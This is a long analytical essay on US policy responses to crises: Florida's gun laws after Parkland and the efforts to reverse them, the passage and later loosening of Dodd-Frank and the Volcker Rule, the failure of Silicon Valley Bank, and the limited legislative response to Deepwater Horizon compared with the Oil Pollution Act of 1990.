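It is less clear whether Republican legislators loosen gun laws after mass shootings because they want to or because gun owners press them to. Luca and colleagues tested whether the effect was stronger in states with more gun owners and found no sign that it was. They estimated ownership from the share of suicides involving a gun. The result slightly favours the explanation that legislators act on their own views. However, it is weak evidence, because a small, organised group can press legislators hard even in a state where most people own no guns.

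### Florida after Parkland

On 14 February 2018 a 19-year-old with a semi-automatic rifle killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. On 9 March the Republican governor, Rick Scott, who had strong support from the NRA, signed a broad school-safety law that tightened gun restrictions in several ways. The legislature was also Republican, so Luca and colleagues' results would suggest looser gun laws or no new ones.

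Florida's law raised the minimum age for buying rifles and shotguns from 18 to 21. Federal law already largely prevented people under 21 from buying handguns. WUSF (2025) reported that younger people could still receive a long gun as a gift, with limits, and that the rule exempted police, corrections officers and active-duty military. The law also extended the state's three-day waiting period from handguns to long guns, banned bump stocks (devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun), and let courts temporarily remove guns from dangerous people. Unlike the 2013 Senate amendment, it addressed the attack that prompted it, since the new age limit would have barred the gunman from buying his rifle.

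Several things may explain why Florida was an exception. Its annual session was under way, so legislators had to vote while news coverage was still heavy and student survivors were lobbying them in person. The death toll was well above ten, the level at which Luca and colleagues saw some tightening of gun laws. The law also included part of what gun-rights supporters wanted, because it let school districts arm trained staff, though not most classroom teachers. One case cannot separate these explanations, but the timing seems especially important, because if the session had ended in January, legislators would have had about a year to let the matter drop.

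The 2019 law extended Florida's armed-staff program to classroom teachers. Luca and colleagues reasonably cite it as an example of Republicans loosening gun laws after a shooting, but their method links a shooting only to laws from the following calendar year. If their data had run to 2019, they would have linked Parkland to this law and not to the much larger one passed within weeks of the shooting.

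### Attempts to undo the Florida law

CBS News reported that the Florida House has voted every year from 2023 to 2026 to lower the minimum age for buying long guns back to 18. The 2025 bill passed 78 to 34, according to The Capitolist's *House Passes Bill Lowering Firearm Purchase Age to 18*. The 2026 bill passed 74 to 37, according to WKMG's *Florida House backs lower gun buying age* (2026). Its sponsor, Tyler Sirois, presented it as a matter of Second Amendment rights. The 2026 vote came nine months after a deadly shooting at Florida State University, for which police arrested a 20-year-old.

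The state Senate, also Republican, has stopped the repeal each time, usually by not taking it up. Its president, Ben Albritton, is an NRA member who opposed the 2025 bill but left the question open in 2026, according to Local 10's *Florida lawmakers move to lower long gun purchase age back to 18* (2026). Parkland families disagree about the age limit. The procedural advantage that helps opponents block a new law also protects an existing one. In Florida, a chamber leader can block a bill without a filibuster by declining to schedule a vote.

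On 30 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the age limit (Chung 2026, *US Supreme Court turns away cases testing firearm age restrictions*, Reuters). That leaves in place a lower court's decision upholding the limit, but does not settle the constitutional question nationally.

The waiting period is less secure. The NRA and others sued to end it, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sided with them (Soule, 2026, *Florida's gun waiting period could end as state AG sides with challengers*). In June 2026 he agreed to a settlement under which the court would declare the three-day wait unconstitutional. This would have removed part of the post-Parkland law without a vote in the legislature. On 28 October a federal judge refused to enter the agreed judgment, according to *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment* (Charles, 2026), an article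 on the conservative site Townhall that criticises the refusal. The waiting period remains in effect.

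## The Dodd-Frank Act and the Volcker Rule after 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an 848-page law that made the most ambitious change to American financial regulation since the 1930s. But the act left most of the details to agencies, and over the next decade banks and their allies persuaded agencies, courts and later Congresses to weaken parts of it. Their longest fight was over the Volcker Rule, a section of the act that bars banks from trading for their own profit.

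*The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (Woolley and Ziegler, 2011) cites an estimate that American financial institutions lost at least $1.1 trillion in the crisis. Unemployment rose from 4.5 percent in April 2007 to 10.1 percent in October 2009. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The public deeply resented the bailouts, and prosecutors charged very few senior bankers.

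Dodd-Frank created a council of regulators to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to police products such as mortgages and credit cards. It also put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision. It did not break up the largest banks, and the Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment to shrink them, with 27 Democrats opposed. Woolley and Ziegler argue that both parties were trying to stay on good terms with Wall Street while responding to public anger. The law made substantial changes but left most existing agencies and firms in place.

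### The case for and against the ban

Proprietary trading means buying and selling securities with a firm's own money to profit from price changes, rather than trading for customers. Hedge funds do this routinely. Critics object to banks doing it because the government insures their deposits, so the public carries part of the risk.

Suppose a bank has $10 million of its owners' money and $90 million in insured deposits, and makes a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $20 million. If the bet succeeds, the owners gain $20 million. If it fails, the owners lose their $10 million and the deposit insurance fund has to cover the other $10 million. On average the owners gain $5 million and the fund loses $5 million, although the bet's average gain is zero. Real banks pay insurance premiums and face limits on risk, which reduce the incentive to make such bets but do not remove it.

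In a January 2009 report by the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and academics, former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker proposed restricting banks' trading for their own profit. He wanted to restore part of the separation between ordinary banking and securities dealing that the Glass-Steagall Act had imposed from 1933 until its repeal in 1999. Supporters also argued that a bank trading for itself may profit at its customers' expense.

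The Obama administration at first resisted the ban on proprietary trading. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, and Lawrence Summers, the president's chief economic adviser, thought that closer supervision and higher capital requirements would protect the public better. (Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses.) Some economists outside the government doubted that the ban would have made any difference in 2008, because banks lost the most on mortgages. Before the act, separate proprietary trading desks brought in only about 3 percent of bank revenue.

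The reform coalition Americans for Financial Reform disagreed. AFR Education Fund's *Volcker Rule Report* (2018) describes business models built on proprietary trading at big banks as central to the crisis. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as proprietary trading. Banks lost a great deal on mortgage securities they owned, but they had acquired many of these while packaging securities for sale to customers, an activity the Volcker Rule still allows.

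### The Senate compromise

The ban became part of the bill because the Democrats lost a Senate seat. On 19 January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won the Massachusetts seat that the Democrat Ted Kennedy had held until his death. Two days later Obama appeared beside Volcker and endorsed his proposal. Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), a study of how the rule took shape, notes that most observers connected the endorsement to the election, since the administration needed to show voters that it was tough on Wall Street.

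Brown's victory also took away the Democrats' sixtieth Senate vote, so the bill needed Republican support, including his own. According to press reports that Krawiec cites, he used this position to protect financial firms in his state. One result was an exemption that let a bank invest up to 3 percent of its core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds, which reportedly helped the Boston bank State Street. The Senate passed the act in July 2010 by 60 votes to 39, with Brown voting in favour.

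The statute bars banks and their affiliates from proprietary trading and, beyond the 3 percent allowance, from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds. It lists nine exceptions to the trading ban. Banks may still trade to hedge (offset) their own risks, to carry out customers' orders, and to underwrite securities (help a company or government sell new ones). They may also make markets, the exception that caused the most argument.

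### Telling market-making from proprietary trading

A market-maker is a dealer who stands ready to buy when customers want to sell and to sell when they want to buy. Many corporate bonds trade only a few times a month, so a pension fund that needs cash today may have no buyer except a market-maker.

Suppose a pension fund offers a bank $50 million of such bonds. The bank buys them at 98 cents on the dollar and sells them two weeks later to an insurance company at 101 cents, making $1.5 million. If the bank's normal margin for this service is a quarter of a cent on the dollar, $125,000 of that is payment for the service and the other $1,375,000 came from a rise in the price.

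Now suppose a trader at the same bank expects the bonds to rise, buys them from the same fund and sells them two weeks later at the same prices. The records of the two trades would look identical, although the first trader was serving a customer and the second was betting with the bank's money. Krawiec says the main difference between permitted and forbidden trades is often the trader's motive, which a regulator cannot see.

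The statute tries to get around this problem by limiting a market-maker's holdings to what customers can reasonably be expected to demand in the near term. If this desk's customers usually buy about $100 million of such bonds a month, holding $50 million looks like market-making and holding $1 billion does not. Holding $300 million is arguable, because the dealer may say that it expects demand to pick up. A strict reading would push dealers to hold less, so customers might wait longer or accept worse prices, while a loose reading would let banks keep betting and call it market-making.

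### Who took part in the rulemaking

Congress assigned five agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to draw these lines. They published a proposed rule in October 2011 and a final one in December 2013. The agencies had agreed to disclose their meetings on Dodd-Frank, so Krawiec could count who met with them before the proposal, a period researchers can rarely observe. Krawiec and Liu's *The Volcker Rule* (2015) extended the count to the final rule. The table groups their categories.

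| Who met the agencies | Before the proposal | After the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and similar financial institutions | 250 (56%) | 345 (36%) |
| Asset managers and insurers | 87 (19%) | 188 (20%) |
| Law firms, trade groups and lobbyists | 68 (15%) | 219 (23%) |
| Non-financial companies | 12 (3%) | 22 (2%) |
| Public interest groups and unions | 19 (4%) | 108 (11%) |
| Academics, members of Congress, governments, others | 12 (3%) | 65 (7%) |
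| Total | 448 | 947 |

Business interests therefore had about 93 percent of the meetings before the proposal and 82 percent after it. In the first period JPMorgan Chase attended 27 meetings, almost as many as all the unions, public interest groups, senators and others who might have argued the opposite side. Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, met the chair of the SEC and two of her senior staff with no other firm present, while unions and advocacy groups mostly shared their meetings.

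In late 2010 the new council of regulators asked for public comments on the Volcker Rule and received about 8,000, of which 7,316 were versions of a single form letter from three advocacy groups. Krawiec found 515 other letters from private individuals, averaging 86 words. Many were furious, and the title of her article comes from one of them, but hardly any suggested definitions. One consisted of the word "regulate". The longest comment, from the securities industry's main trade association, was 19,500 words. After the agencies published the proposed rule, they received 18,450 more letters, of which only 381 were unique.

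Nobody can infer from these counts alone that the industry got what it wanted, and Krawiec does not claim to. But it is fairly clear how taking part early and in detail can shape a rule:

1. Agencies do most of their drafting before they publish a proposal. A court may strike down a final rule that departs too far from the proposed one, so the proposal has to be nearly finished.
2. The drafters have to settle specific questions, such as how long a bank may hold a bond before the trade looks suspicious. Someone who supplies trading data and replacement wording is useful to them. A letter demanding that they enforce the law may tell them that the public cares, but it does not answer the question.
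3. Most industry visitors wanted confirmation that the rule would not forbid something they already did. Each such request the agencies grant adds a definition, an exemption or a condition.

Disagreement within an industry can correct for this, because rival firms give the agency competing information. Hedge funds mostly lobbied for a narrow rule because banks invested in their funds, though Krawiec had expected them to welcome a ban on their competitors at the banks. Banks also recruited allies among their customers. Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* cites a Bloomberg report that some banks recommended consultants and law firms to help clients write letters.

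The industry did not win every point. Krawiec cites research that found interest groups had less influence over rules that got more attention from Congress, and the senators who sponsored the ban, Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin, kept in touch with the agencies throughout. JPMorgan's loss of about $6 billion in 2012, on trades it had presented as hedging, also helped them, and the final rule treated hedging more strictly than the proposal had.

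The finished Volcker Rule document ran to 953 pages, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Battles That Shaped Dodd-Frank* (2013), though much of this was the agencies' explanation of their choices. Volcker blamed lobbyists for the length and complexity of the proposed versions (GlobalCapital's *Volcker Blames Financial Lobbyists For Complicating His Rule*). Lobbying probably explains much of it, but the line between permitted and forbidden trades would have been hard to draw even without lobbying. Opponents could then cite the complexity as a reason to loosen the rule.

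### Delay, and the rollback of 2018 to 2020

The Volcker Rule was one of many late rules. By June 2013 regulators had missed 175 of the 279 Dodd-Frank deadlines that had passed, according to Wilmarth (2013), in *Turning a Blind Eye*. He describes how the industry lobbied agencies, sued to overturn finished rules, and backed bills to repeal parts of the act. He attributes the industry's success to money, to finance's growing weight in the economy, and to the movement of people between Wall Street and Washington. In 2011 a federal court struck down an SEC rule under the act that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, because the agency had not analysed costs and benefits adequately. The agencies drafted detailed limits on bankers' incentive pay, but by 2018 they had not adopted any.

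The trading ban took effect in July 2015, and the Federal Reserve gave banks until July 2017 to give up some older fund investments. Volcker said that bankers who advise whole industries on restructuring ought to be able to reorganise themselves in five years. He remarked that "lobbying is eternal" and wondered whether they were waiting for the law to change.

Congress loosened the law in 2018 with the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The act exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule. It also raised the asset level at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The bill cleared the Senate's 60-vote threshold, passing 67 to 31, because 17 members of the Democratic caucus joined the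 Republicans. The change was easier to support because community banks did little proprietary trading and could fairly complain about the cost of proving it.

The agencies loosened the Volcker Rule further in 2019. They dropped the 2013 version's presumption that any position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank proved otherwise. They also began to presume that a market-making desk complies if it stays within risk limits that the bank itself sets based on expected customer demand. In the bond example above, the bank could now set a limit of $300 million and stay within it, and a regulator who thought the limit too high would have to challenge it. In 2020 the agencies also allowed banks to invest in venture capital funds and funds that make loans.

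When regulators first proposed revising the Volcker Rule in 2018, AFR Education Fund warned that the changes would make an already compromised rule ineffective. Opponents of the rule thought the revisions overdue. Press and Berlau (2017) argued in *The Case against the Volcker Rule* that it made securities harder to trade and so made it harder for small businesses to raise money. It is hard to establish whether banks are again trading for themselves, because most of the evidence is confidential.

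Several large banks had closed their proprietary trading desks, or said they would, before the rule was written. The House voted in 2017 to repeal the ban on such trading, but the Senate, where a full repeal would normally take 60 votes, did not take up the bill. The rule therefore still exists, but it is narrower than in 2013 and relies more on trusting banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. They took out about $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next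 morning, together about 85 percent of all deposits. The government closed the bank and guaranteed every deposit, including the uninsured ones.

The Volcker Rule was irrelevant to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, since it has always allowed banks to hold and trade government bonds. The dispute is about the 2018 law that raised the asset threshold for strict supervision. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise it. Under Dodd-Frank's original threshold of $50 billion, the bank would have come under tougher standards years before it collapsed. The 2018 law also gave the Federal Reserve discretion over banks of this size, which it used in 2019 to apply lighter rules to them.

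In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors, who had 31 warnings outstanding against the bank but had been slow to force changes. It also concluded that the lighter rules and the less assertive supervision that came with them had contributed. Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Fed adopted the lighter rules, rejected that conclusion. Both men had a stake in the dispute, as Barr had helped design Dodd-Frank at the Treasury. Barney Frank, the Democrat after whom the act is named, also doubted that the 2018 law was to blame, but he had supported a higher threshold for the stricter rules and sat on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

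The strict rules would have had mixed effects:

- **Liquid assets.** Large banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the old requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Meeting it would not have covered a run on 85 percent of deposits, but the shortfall might have forced the managers to act sooner.
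- **Capital.** The old rules would have made the bank subtract about $1.9 billion of unrealised bond losses from its reported capital. It had roughly $15 billion more in losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, and no version of the rules counted those. They nearly equalled its owners' entire stake of about $16 billion.
- **Stress tests.** These estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. Under the newer rules the bank would not have faced its first Federal Reserve test until 2024. But the main scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test would probably have missed the danger.

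The rollback probably made the failure somewhat more likely, mainly by delaying close scrutiny of the bank. The evidence does not show that the old rules would have prevented the failure, because supervisors already knew about several of the problems and had the power to act.

### Capital requirements in 2026

The most important change after 2008 was probably the increase in bank capital, which came from agency rules and the international Basel III agreement as well as from Dodd-Frank. Large banks now hold more than twice as much capital as before the crisis, an increase of about $1 trillion, according to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026). Higher capital protects a bank without anyone having to judge a trader's motives. It makes the owners bear more of any loss, including losses on mortgage lending, which the Volcker Rule did not restrict.

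After Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed in July 2023 to apply tougher capital rules to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The banks fought the proposal hard, and the agencies never finished it. In March 2026, under President Trump's appointees, the agencies replaced it with proposals to reduce capital requirements. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) gives estimated cuts of up to 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for regional banks and 7.8 percent for community banks. A large bank with twice its pre-crisis capital would still have about 1.9 times its pre-crisis capital after a 4.8 percent cut.

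One change prompted by the 2023 bank failures did survive. Regional banks would have to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds in their capital, a requirement phased in over five years, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

Supporters say that lower requirements would bring lending back from less regulated firms, whose share of lending has grown since the crisis. Mendez (2026), in *New capital proposals set the banking industry on a dangerous course*, finds worrying similarities to earlier credit crises. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has been weakened more. In 2025 Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half, in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

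### Coffee's cycle and Romano's objection

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this pattern is normal. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) he described a "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, politicians can make a name for themselves by organising normally scattered groups such as investors and taxpayers, and they get a strict law passed. Then public attention moves on, enforcement softens, exemptions multiply, and the better-organised side slowly gets its way. Coffee relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake will beat large groups whose members each have a little. In finance the committed minority is a few dozen firms with permanent staff in Washington, whereas on guns it is voters.

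In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), Coffee wrote that Dodd-Frank had moved through the cycle unusually fast. The banking and securities laws of the 1930s stood mostly untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank lasted a few years. He explained this partly by the public's lack of a clear idea of who was to blame or what the new rules were for. Few people have a view on the size at which a bank should face stricter supervision. Banks could also offer the public easier loans under looser rules, which was popular.

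Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, interprets the same history differently. Her *Regulating in the Dark* argues that Congress writes financial laws in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It adopts proposals that already existed, leaves the difficult questions to agencies, and produces a law that is hard to repeal. She would have such laws expire after a few years unless Congress, with better information, votes to renew them. On this view, the later loosening of the rules may have corrected mistakes in the original law.

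The Volcker Rule supports much of her account. The administration's economists thought it would not work, and it was added to the bill after the Democrats lost an election. Larry Wall, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, points out that Obama signed Dodd-Frank six months before the commission Congress had set up to investigate the crisis published its report (Wall (2015)). Congress was better informed on other parts of the act. Woolley and Ziegler note that experts had largely agreed on several reforms before 2009, and that analyses of the crisis were plentiful.

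Romano's claim that bad crisis laws stay in place looks weaker. Coffee concedes that rushed laws can go too far and thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, but Congress raised it even though no expiry date forced it to act. He suspects that the new level of $250 billion is too high, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank gives that some support. Coffee's theory has a similar weakness, since a sensible correction and a win for lobbyists can look the same from outside. It also does not explain why capital has stayed near double its old level through two Trump administrations.

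The bank failures of 2023 led to proposals for stricter rules but no major banking law, perhaps because the government had protected every depositor and few voters lost anything.

An expiry date would have been risky. A five-year limit on Dodd-Frank would have run out in July 2015, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against the act, controlled both chambers of Congress and could have set the terms of any renewal. Wall suggests a way to meet part of Romano's objection without that risk. He argues that many weaknesses in the financial system are visible before a crisis, so analysts should prepare good remedies for when Congress is willing to act.

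## Deepwater Horizon and the offshore drilling bill

In 2010, while Congress was finishing the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest offshore oil spill in American history was spreading through the Gulf of Mexico. The House passed a broad bill on drilling safety and liability a little over three months after the spill began. The Senate never voted on that bill or on one of its own. The executive branch made most of the changes that followed, and it can also reverse them.

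### The blowout and the House bill

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in deep water off Louisiana and exploded on the rig, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died. Oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days, until BP capped the well on 15 July. The Associated Press's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) puts the total at nearly 5 million barrels. A federal court found that about 3.2 million barrels had reached the sea, around twelve times what the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in Alaska in 1989.

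The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected rigs for safety. Critics in both parties thought it was too close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that agency employees accepted gifts from energy companies and had sex and used drugs with the companies' employees.

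Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, had introduced a bill in September 2009 to overhaul how the government leases land and seabed for drilling. After the spill, House committees added provisions on safety and liability, and the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources (CLEAR) Act became the House's main response. Members set out its contents in the debate of 30 July 2010, printed in the Congressional Record's *Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act of 2010* (2010):

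- Blowout preventers, the stacks of valves on the seabed that are supposed to seal a runaway well, would need two sets of blades able to cut the drill pipe and close the well. They would also need backup controls that work if the rig loses contact.
- Independent inspectors would certify blowout preventers, well designs and cementing plans. The regulator would choose the inspectors and the oil companies would pay them.
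- Chief executives would have to certify that their wells were safe and that the company could quickly stop a blowout.
- The Minerals Management Service would be split up by statute, with an academy and stricter ethics rules for inspectors.
- Companies would lose the $75 million cap on what they owe for economic damage from an offshore spill.
- A new fee of $2 a barrel would apply to oil from federal leases, onshore as well as offshore, and the bill would guarantee money for buying and conserving land.

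Doc Hastings of Washington, who led the Republican side, objected that much of this had nothing to do with the spill. He counted $22 billion in new energy taxes and over $30 billion in unrelated spending. Rahall answered that the Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to reduce deficits by $5.3 billion. That answered the complaint about cost, but Hastings's objection about relevance was fair, because a fee on an onshore well does nothing to prevent a blowout at sea.

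Hastings also wanted to wait for the investigations, including one by a commission President Obama had appointed. Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chaired the energy committee, replied that nine hearings had already shown how BP took risks with the well's design and cement. The commission's report the following January supported Waxman on the main points, so waiting would probably not have changed the safety provisions much.

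The House passed the bill 209 to 193, with several Democrats from oil-producing states voting against it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House passes bill in response to accident, spill in gulf* (2010). The same day, the House voted 315 to 93 to protect offshore workers who report safety violations. Waxman's committee had earlier approved the drilling-safety provisions as a separate bill, 48 to 0. Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who had helped write them, called some of them worthwhile but urged members to reject the combined bill because of its taxes.

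### Why the Senate never voted

The spill complicated climate legislation in the Senate. Three weeks before the blowout, Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling, partly to attract votes for a bill limiting carbon emissions. The spill made it much harder to offer drilling in exchange for votes. On 22 July Senate Democrats gave up on the larger climate and energy bill. Associated Press' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010) reported that the bill's lead sponsor, John Kerry of Massachusetts, said he did not have a single Republican vote.

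Harry Reid, the majority leader, then proposed a narrower bill that would remove the liability cap, tighten drilling rules, and subsidise home insulation and electric and natural gas vehicles. He planned a procedural vote for 4 August but cancelled it the day before. Republicans said they needed more time to consider the bill, and they could block it with a filibuster.

The Democratic caucus had 59 members, one short of the 60 needed for cloture. No Republican would support the bill, and two Democrats, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, opposed ending the liability cap, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI, 2010). Reid was therefore at least three votes short. Ferrechio, in *Senate Dems scrap energy bill for the summer*, reports opposition from liberals as well as moderates, and Roll Call's *Reid Punting on Oil Spill Bill* (2010) describes a rift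 among Democrats over the abandoned carbon cap. Under simple majority rule, Reid could have lost Landrieu, Begich and several others and still passed the bill.

By then the emergency was easing. On 3 August, the day Reid cancelled the vote, BP was pumping material into the well to plug it (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Democrats shelve oil spill legislation until fall*). Jonathan Ramseur, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, later observed in *Oil Spill Legislation in the 112th Congress* (2012) that Congress's interest in oil spills has historically "waxed and waned" with the memory of the last one. It is hard to show that capping the well lost Reid any votes, because there is no sign that he had 60 while the oil was flowing. But the Senate had spent the weeks of greatest public anger on other things, including Dodd-Frank, which it passed on 15 July, the day the leak stopped.

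Reid promised to try again in September, but the Senate never voted on the bill, and in November Republicans won control of the House. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a new version in 2011 that included many of the CLEAR Act's provisions and some of the commission's recommendations. The new House instead passed bills to expand offshore drilling. According to *Republicans in Congress Have Blocked Reforms*, from Senator Markey's office, former members of the commission said these bills went against their findings.

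A narrower bill might have passed in 2010. The unanimous committee vote suggests that Republicans could accept stricter rules for wells. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the senior Republican on the Senate energy committee, asked for a bipartisan text on safety and a "workable" provision on liability (Senator Murkowski's office, *The demise of the spill bill*). Senators risk little by supporting a bill in committee, and Republicans might have found reasons to refuse even a bill limited to safety so close to an election. Still, Democrats combined safety with energy subsidies and unlimited liability, which gave opponents several good reasons to oppose the bill and probably prevented a modest safety law from passing.

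### The dispute over the liability cap

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes a company that spills oil offshore pay the whole cost of removing it, but limits what it owes for other damage, such as lost fishing income. In 2010 the limit was $75 million. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, but proving that can take years. A court found BP grossly negligent in September 2014, more than four years after the blowout.

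Suppose a spill causes $10 billion in damage on top of the clean-up. Under the cap, the company owes $75 million. A federal trust fund, funded by a tax on oil, could at the time add up to $1 billion per spill. Nobody would have had to pay the remaining $8.9 billion. BP, however, agreed with Obama to set aside $20 billion, and it paid claims well above its limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. These payments helped people on the Gulf coast, but they may also have made raising the cap seem less urgent to Congress.

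Supporters of unlimited liability argued that the cap encourages companies to take risks at other people's expense, much as deposit insurance can encourage banks to gamble. Mark Green, writing for the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, said that unlimited liability would drive most companies out of the Gulf because they could not buy insurance (Green (2010), in *Senate Leaders Took Right Step to Shelve Flawed Spill Bill*). The industry had an interest in saying so, but some oil-state Democrats also warned that the House bill would put independent producers out of business (Hughes, in *US House passes offshore drilling bill 209-193*).

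The effect of removing the cap depends heavily on the size of the company. If the operator in the example were worth $1 billion, removing the cap would recover at most $1 billion of the $10 billion before the company went bankrupt. To protect victims, the law would also have to require operators to prove in advance that they could pay, the requirement that small firms would find hardest to meet. Republicans proposed a pool in which offshore operators would share the cost of large spills. A pool would keep small companies in business and pay victims, but each company would have less reason to be careful unless its contributions depended on its safety record.

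Congress has never raised the cap. The Interior Department can adjust it for inflation and first did so in January 2015, raising it to $133.65 million (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014)). After a smaller increase, it rose to $167.8 million in May 2023 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023)). That is worth about as much as $75 million was in 1990 and is less than 1 percent of what BP set aside in 2010.

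### Why the Exxon Valdez led to a law

The Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months later, after the Senate passed the final text 99–0 and the House 360–0. The act required new oil tankers to have double hulls, phased out most single-hulled ones, and made shipping companies and oil facilities plan for large spills. The volume of oil spilled each year then fell. *Oil Spills in U.S. Coastal Waters* (Ramseur, 2009) attributes part of this decline to actions prompted by the Exxon Valdez spill.

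Both spills were enormous and caused public outrage, so the difference has to come from somewhere else. There are several candidates.

Congress had been trying to pass a single oil pollution law for more than 15 years before the Exxon Valdez spill, according to Congressional Research Service testimony to the Senate. Members knew the arguments, and they settled the biggest unresolved question, whether federal law should preempt stricter state laws, by leaving the state laws in place. After Deepwater Horizon in 2010, Congress also had a bill to work from, but it dealt mainly with leasing and revenue, and members had to write the safety and liability sections in a few weeks.

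The 1990 law applied mainly to ships. It protected Alaska's fishing industry and did not threaten the state's oil production, so Alaska's two Republican senators could support it. The CLEAR Act would have raised the cost of drilling itself, and many people in Louisiana depended on drilling for work. They wanted BP to pay, but they also wanted the rigs running again, especially after the administration halted deepwater drilling. The senators whose votes Reid most needed came from states where the industry was a large employer.

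The 1990 act, which passed unanimously, capped the liability of tanker owners and also set the $75 million cap that Democrats tried to abolish twenty years later. Reid's bill would have gone further than the 1990 Congress did on liability, the issue that mattered most to the industry.

Republicans and Democrats cooperated in 1990, and the Republican president was willing to sign their bill. In 2010 the spill followed long fights over health care, climate and financial reform, and Republicans expected to gain seats in November.

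Congress had about 19 months between the Exxon Valdez spill in early 1989 and the next congressional election, but only six and a half months between the Deepwater Horizon explosion and the 2010 election. If Congress had moved as fast as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, a law would have reached the president in September 2011, eight months after Republicans took control of the House.

Further accidents in 1989 also helped. That June, three vessels spilled oil within about a day off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston, which gave more members of Congress a local reason to care. This resembles a pattern in research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which policy windows open only after similar events accumulate.

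Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The calendar and the position of the affected states seem the most important.

### The commission's recommendations

Obama's commission published its report in January 2011. Its leaders were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida, and William Reilly, a Republican who had headed the Environmental Protection Agency. Seven former commissioners then formed a group called Oil Spill Commission Action to press for the recommended reforms. The group published report cards on progress, starting with *Assessing Progress* (2012). The table compares some of the main recommendations with what followed.

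| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| An independent safety agency inside the Interior Department, whose head has technical expertise and a fixed term | Interior created a separate safety bureau by order in 2011. Congress did not put it into law |
| Fees on the industry to give the regulator steady funding | Congress still sets the regulator's budget each year |
| A much higher liability cap | Interior raised it for inflation only |
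| An industry safety institute, independent of lobbying | The industry set one up in 2011 under its main trade group |
| 80 percent of water-pollution fines from the spill for restoring the Gulf | Congress enacted this in 2012 |

In April 2012 the former commissioners gave the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D (Los Angeles Times, *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, 2012). Graham said that "Congress has yet to enact one piece of legislation to make drilling safer" (Insurance Journal, *Gulf Oil Spill Commission Criticizes Congress for Inaction*, 2012). A year later Congress got a D+ and the industry a B−, though the commissioners thought the industry's safety institute was still too close to the trade group (Taylor, *Former spill commissioners have ‘major concern’ with Congress’ inaction*, 2013). The grades were based on whether each group had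 followed the commissioners' own advice, so they are weak evidence of how safe drilling had become.

In June 2010, Congress let the government take advances of up to $100 million at a time from the trust fund for the spill response (Congressional Research Service, *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress*, 2010). Ramseur (2010) describes the spill provisions enacted by early October 2010 as short-term measures, and says a Coast Guard bill then awaiting Obama's signature made more substantial changes.

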